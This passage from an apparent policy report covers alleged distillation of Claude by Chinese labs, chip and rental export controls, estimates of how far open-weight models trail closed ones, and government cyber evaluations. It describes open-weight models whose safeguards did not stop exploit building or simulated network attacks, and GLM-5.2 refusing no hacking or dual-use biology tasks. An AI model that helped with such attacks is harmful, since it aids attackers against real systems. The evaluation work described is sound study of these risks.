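| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, operating a computer, multi-step work with software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and multi-step work with software tools |

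Anthropic attributed the accounts by comparing network addresses and other technical records, and traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. That month OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least 2024 (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).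 The agencies claimed that DeepSeek had used several American models to train R1 and that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot had already told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because Anthropic holds the account records and the accused companies hold the training data. Some researchers compare the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to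 training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

Skeptics also ask whether the practice is unusual. Fortune (2026) observed that people dispute where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs. The American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

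The size of the Chinese models' gains is harder to establish than the copying itself. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely.

### What distillation can transfer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In distillation as researchers first defined it, the student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training lowers the sum

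L = −Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w and q(w) is the student's. Suppose a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 8% and something else 2%. The student then learns the right answer and also which mistake is the most tempting. A customer who receives only the written answer sees "Canberra" and has to collect many more answers to learn as much. Companies that distill a rival's closed model generally train on such written answers.

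A stronger model's outputs are valuable because they give the student model worked solutions to imitate on problems it can't yet solve through reinforcement learning. The stronger model can also grade answers that no program can check, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude partly for this.

Distillation can take little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. If an average exchange with Claude had 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges came to 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times as much, and DeepSeek's 150,000 came to 1.5 billion. Claude's outputs are therefore unlikely to account for much of DeepSeek's progress, though the company may also have used other models.

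Epoch AI compares R1 with versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, after DeepSeek had trained them on R1's examples:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
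| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model gets 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get 25%, and the smallest model's score reflects little knowledge of the science. The table lists R1's 37 billion active parameters, but R1 has 671 billion in total, so it has much more room to store facts than the 32-billion-parameter model.

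Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in ordinary use, because their developers can aim the training at those tests. To reason well across many kinds of tasks, a distilled model usually still needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, so its developer has to build the training environments and pay for the compute.

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a model trained on Claude's coding answers sees few of its refusals, and Anthropic's filters and account bans stay on its own servers. But the developer of a distilled model could add its own safeguards, and Anthropic's post describes no attack carried out with such a model.

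A leading developer that keeps its best model internal protects it from copying as well as from misuse, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't query. Releasing a public version lets rivals copy some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable to offer the public some of the capabilities of its restricted model Mythos, and the American agencies say Moonshot distilled Fable.

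### Can a follower make up for a tenth of the compute?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate through innovation, imitation or distillation. To catch up this way, a developer needs methods that help it more than they help the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

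Ho doubts that innovation favors the smaller developers. Having less compute encourages them to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek's GRPO shows that such ideas can succeed. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions work better in larger models. Leading companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

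Imitation saves some research, but apparently not most of it, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Ho also cites an economic study of firms working on similar technologies, in which a 10% increase in other firms' research raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is different from AI capability, but the study gives no reason to expect a tenfold benefit.

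Distillation is the most promising of the three, because the weaker developer gains from it and the leader mostly doesn't. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 model outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho's guess, which he calls weak, is that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow ability, which matters for safety because a malicious user may need only one.

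The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a similar estimate, reported by 80,000 Hours, that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models. This is equivalent to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would reduce the 16-fold gap in computing power to an effective fourfold gap. The estimate also fits the actual Chinese lag, which is half what one would expect from computing power alone. But other things also help followers, including published research, hiring and their own inventions, so attributing the whole difference to distillation probably overstates its effect.

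### Papers, people, theft and open releases

Publications can spread know-how even when they leave out the details. An academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, while knowing only the broad outline of its design. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, used perhaps half the compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. DeepMind's full paper did not come out until the day the team published its own.

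Researchers also carry knowledge to new employers. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta. Such moves are usually legal, and a person who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files. Chinese researchers also move to the United States, and most who join American institutions stay there.

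Some employees do take files. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centers while secretly working for Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Stolen weights would be worse for the leader than stolen documents. There is no publicly documented case of a rival stealing a frontier model's weights, but weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Releasing a model in stages works only if every early recipient keeps it secure.

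A model the size of R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on one hard drive. Security teams therefore limit who can reach the weights, watch for unusual access and restrict how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Copying such a model out takes under two hours at 100 megabytes per second but almost eight days at one megabyte per second, so a lower speed limit gives defenders much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025.

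Developers can build on open-weight models without stealing them. In November 2023, the Chinese startup 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used technology from Meta's LLaMA. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said that the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. By June 2026, American developers could also build on Chinese models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing strong open-weight models.

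### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

A follower that knows how to train a model still needs the computing power to do it. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. American and Dutch restrictions keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and since December 2024 US rules have also banned the sale to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States has only 16 times as much computing power as China because China uses so many American chips. Those chips should make up about two thirds of China's total by the end of 2027, and without them the gap would be roughly 48-fold.

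Chinese companies buy some of the chips legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. The companies instead bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards, built for gaming and design, that fall just within the export limits.

Smugglers supply others. One network, which moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that banned chips worth $1 billion entered China within a few months of 2025. Enforcement can reduce the flow. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

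Renting chips is the largest of these channels. US rules long restricted where chips could go but not who could use them remotely, so a Chinese company could train models on Nvidia's best chips in another country. ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to take it home.

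### The restrictions of autumn 2026

American companies and agencies had been promising for months to act against distillation. In May, Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, twelve times the February total. The NSA, FBI and CISA advised companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they found and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

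On October 12 Anthropic announced stronger defenses for Claude's reasoning, the most valuable material for a distiller. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and has restricted ways of manipulating a conversation to reveal it. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens and that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

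These are the company's own measurements, and they include only the extraction it detects. A 90% reduction in tokens also may not reduce the benefit by 90%. If MiniMax's estimated 130 billion tokens had been cut by 90%, it would still have had 13 billion, three times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. A 99% cut would have left it with 1.3 billion, which is probably too little.

Strict defenses also burden honest customers. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to use. For example, when a developer hides a model's reasoning, legitimate users lose a way to check how it reached an answer.

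A follower can also distill another company's model. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's outputs became harder to get, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One company's defenses do little if a rival's model is nearly as good and less well protected, which is another form of the weakest-link problem.

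A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to rent Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power outside the United States. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

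A rough calculation shows how much training the threshold still allows. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Three months on 750 H100s would therefore give 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half of what R1 took. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4, would take almost thirteen months. The rule leaves room for distillation and other small runs but makes it hard to train a new flagship on a single rented cluster. In VOA's report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on rented compute to hurt mainly the large runs behind flagship models.

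Both restrictions appear to have caused delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because of the defenses against distillation, and the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot relies on rented chips abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot was still looking for capacity in Europe. All of this comes from unnamed sources.

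### Could the lag grow to nine months?

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could grow to about nine months if the defenses against distillation hold, but it doesn't say who made this estimate or how. The article starts from a lag of three to six months, Mozilla's figure for open-weight models in September. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with that gap, a nine-month lag would be only two or three months longer.

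The compute figures suggest that an increase of this size is possible. Suppose that a 16-fold compute gap produces a 13-month lag and that distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by d. The lag in months is then

13 × log(16/d) / log 16.

With d = 4, this gives the present lag of 6.5 months. If better defenses reduced d to 2, the lag would be about 9.8 months, and if they ended distillation, it would return to 13. A lag of nine months would require d to fall to about 2.3. This calculation again attributes to distillation everything that compute doesn't explain, so the true effect may be smaller.

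Considering slower releases gives a similar figure. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until it releases the next one. If Moonshot released a flagship every twelve months instead of every six, and each model was equally close to the frontier at release, its average lag would rise by three months. But if several Chinese developers release models at different times, the best Chinese model at any moment will lag less than Moonshot's.

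The same cycle makes comparisons at a single date misleading. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July but had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. By late November the leading American model scored 65 on one index and the leading Chinese model 47, but the index had recently changed its method, and GLM-5.5 was overdue. The forecast of nine months was therefore plausible but still unconfirmed.

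Even if the controls widen the gap, the effect may not last. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and Chan expects the shift to make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

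## GLM-5.2: measuring how far open-weight models trail

On June 16, 2026, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Depending on the test, it trailed the best closed models by three and a half to seven months.

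The lag limits how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can run a similar model without its developer's oversight.

### How to calculate a lag

If an open-weight model comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high, then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines several difficult tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached first. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months.

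This figure is for a level the frontier had already passed. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open-weight model had reached that score, so nobody could yet calculate how long it would take.

The result also depends on the measurement date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

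### The British cyber tests

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first study of the gap in cyber capabilities. The study covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, web attacks and finding software flaws. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on February 5, so it trailed them by a little over four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. GLM-5.2's result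 held at all four levels of difficulty, but eight expert tasks are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability at the level that worries defenders most.

The second part used simulated networks, or *cyber ranges*, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

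DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the cyber frontier even then. By the formula above, V4-Pro's lag was at least about seven months. The study's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro.

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer ranges. It is also unclear from the number of completed steps whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders, so completing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

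The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one Opus run on a range, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times. Repeated attempts help if V4-Pro solves a task occasionally, but not if the task includes a step it can never complete.

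In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months. It concludes that the gap has narrowed, but it didn't publish the earlier results in detail, and the newer range is based on two models.

### The American assessment

CAISI tested more than cyber skills, and combined the results using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the students are AI models. If model i has capability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

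pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

Researchers find the values of θ and δ that best fit the known results, in this case from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On the center's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with that lead would solve 91% of the tasks that the weaker model solves half the time. The method lets evaluators compare models that weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

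By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released on December 11, 2025, so it lagged by about six months. Its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, consistent with the British result on narrow tasks.

By then, the leading closed models had improved. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. The center tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions would give an attacker less help, so the practical gap for someone using them is smaller than these scores imply.

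### Other series

Epoch AI has the longest general series of lag estimates, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 3.5 months on average, though the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 months to 5.3. The gap varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open-weight models stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

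Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The four-month figure doesn't show that the gap widened from Epoch's first estimate of 3.5 months. The difference is well within that estimate's margin of error, and Epoch had also switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

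Narrower measures mostly give longer lags. A study of how long a task AI can complete in offensive security, summarized in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, put GLM-5, from February 2026, 5.7 months behind. According to *Import AI 452*, its authors used seven existing benchmarks and 291 new tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber tests. (Tom's Hardware described this as a general gap in intelligence, but it covers only cyber skills.)

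GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, which suggests a lag of about four months. Epoch's longer estimate combines several tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as evidence that models similar to Mythos Preview have reached attackers. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a competitor's weak safeguards.

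The most recent figures are from December. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Ergo had come out two days earlier, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached the same level.

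| Measure | Date or period | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023–October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models | 3.5 months |
| AISI, internal cyber tests | January–September 2025 | Leading open-weight and closed models | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | GLM-5 and the closed frontier | 5.7 months |
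| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber capability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months |
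| Barry, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | 2.1 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | December 2026 | Ergo and Fable 5 | 5.8 months |

### Reaching home computers

Most of these models are too large for an ordinary computer. To test GLM-5.2, the American center ran it on Nvidia's data-center chips. Anyone can rent such chips, but the hosting company has a record of the customer and can close the account, whereas nobody oversees a model run on a home computer.

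In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that holds for Opus 4.6, models that match it should run on home computers by about February 2027. But the finding concerns general performance, and small models tend to retain less factual knowledge than large ones, as the distilled versions of R1 showed. A specialized skill might therefore take more or less than a year to reach small models.

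### Why the figures disagree

The lag looks shorter than it is when open-weight developers train their models for public tests. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate is too short for this reason, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

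GLM-5.2 also trails GPT-5.5 by more on the private test, PortBench. It scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, but 42% to 78% on PortBench. This doesn't prove that Z.ai tuned its model to the public test, because PortBench is also harder and leaves more room for models to differ. Some public tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. GLM-5.2 even outscored Mythos Preview on one set of high school mathematics problems, 98% to 95%.

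The lag looks longer than it is when weak *elicitation*, or failing to get a model's best performance, affects the open-weight model more than the model it is compared with. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't optimize its setup for them. In the American assessment, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

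The amount of computing allowed per task can matter much more. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers retried its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Task lengths at this success rate had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, more than almost any lag in the table. An equal token budget is a fair way to compare two models, but an attacker with a cheap model could afford more tokens.

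Release dates also understate the leaders' advantage. Closed developers may use a model internally for months, and sometimes never release it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume, Fable reached the public 114 days later. Measuring from the end of Mythos's training would add about four months to a lag behind Fable. Open-weight developers also take time to release a finished model, so the actual gap between the two companies would be somewhat smaller.

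The estimated lag can change by months depending on how a match is defined. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, which allows for noise but favors the open-weight model. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag for early 2026 would be six months instead of four. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure. Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to rise 8 points.

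The measured gap also depends on the index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the Artificial Analysis calculation with Epoch's index and gets a noticeably different curve. Even two indexes from Artificial Analysis show different gaps between the same models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's late-November score on the Intelligence Index was 28% below Fable 5.2's (47 against 65), but its score on the Progress Index was only 8% lower.

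Six months is a more convincing estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in general ability than three and a half, because the American assessment included a private test and Epoch's stricter definition gives the same figure for the months before GLM-5.2's release. On short cyber tasks, two governments independently found a lag of four months. For a defender preparing for complete attacks on a network, the cyber range results are more relevant. They show a lag of nearly seven months, although the evidence is more limited.

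### The case for convergence

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open-weight models have caught up in half the time with each new era of language models. They identify three eras and use different tests for each, because models eventually outgrow any fixed set. In each era, a closed developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. In the era of reasoning models, the first open-weight model to match o1-preview took 8.5 months. In the current era of *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

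Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each one. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting with that model would shrink the lag from 8.5 months to six, which isn't a halving. Their figure for the reasoning era is also twice Raschka's, because he counts the original R1 as matching o1-preview after 130 days and they count only the improved version released in May 2025.

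The evaluators admit that a model with higher test scores may not be more useful. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

### The case for divergence

People who expect the gap to grow point to the restrictions on chips and distillation in the autumn of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag is weak evidence against this view. Its weights came out two weeks before the American rule on rented chips took effect and about three weeks after Anthropic announced stronger defenses against distillation, so Moonshot could have done most of the training without either obstacle. Open-weight developers may also struggle to repeat the frontier's most recent advances. AISI measured some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it warns against using GLM-5.2's match with a February model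 to predict how soon others will repeat those jumps.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch found that the best models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A four-month lag is a gap of 2 points at that rate, but 4.7 points at the current frontier's rate of 14 points a year. In offensive security, the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so a model that far behind can handle tasks only about half as long as the leader can.

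Faster releases have a similar effect. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leading closed developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. By the time an open-weight model caught up, the frontier had advanced by about two releases in the reasoning era and almost three in the agent era, even though catching up took less time in the agent era. Both sides can therefore be right. Defenders may have fewer months before a given attack capability spreads, while the best closed models give them a larger advantage over attackers who use open-weight ones.

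## Kimi K3: safety practices of followers and leaders compared

Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI tested the model together. They found it much worse at hacking than the best closed models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack.

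In the worked example above, each follower had twenty times the leader's yearly risk, a ratio chosen only for illustration. Tests and company documents can't establish the real ratio, but they show where followers take less care than leaders.

### The joint test

UK AISI / CAISI relied mainly on ExploitBench, the browser test that CAISI had already given GLM-5.2. Carnegie Mellon University built it on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, starting with reaching the flawed code and crashing the program. The last is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2. The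 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

| Result | Best closed US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 6 or 7 | 1 | 0 |

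Kimi K3 reached about a third of the milestones but never the most dangerous one. Zero successes in 41 tasks doesn't prove that it can't reach it, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Small differences in the scores also mean little, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's own assessment two weeks earlier, three points lower than in this evaluation.

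Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average result. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten attempts is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to 45%. The test network also had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers had deliberately included. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and it already has access to the network.

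They called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The closed models again ran without the outer safeguards of their public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not hinder exploit development or the network attack.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does much better on general tests than at hacking. The US government accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about building exploits. If this is right, a leader's filters slow the spread of a dangerous skill as well as its direct misuse. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming. The filters also can't have held back every follower, because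 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built complete exploits a month later, almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

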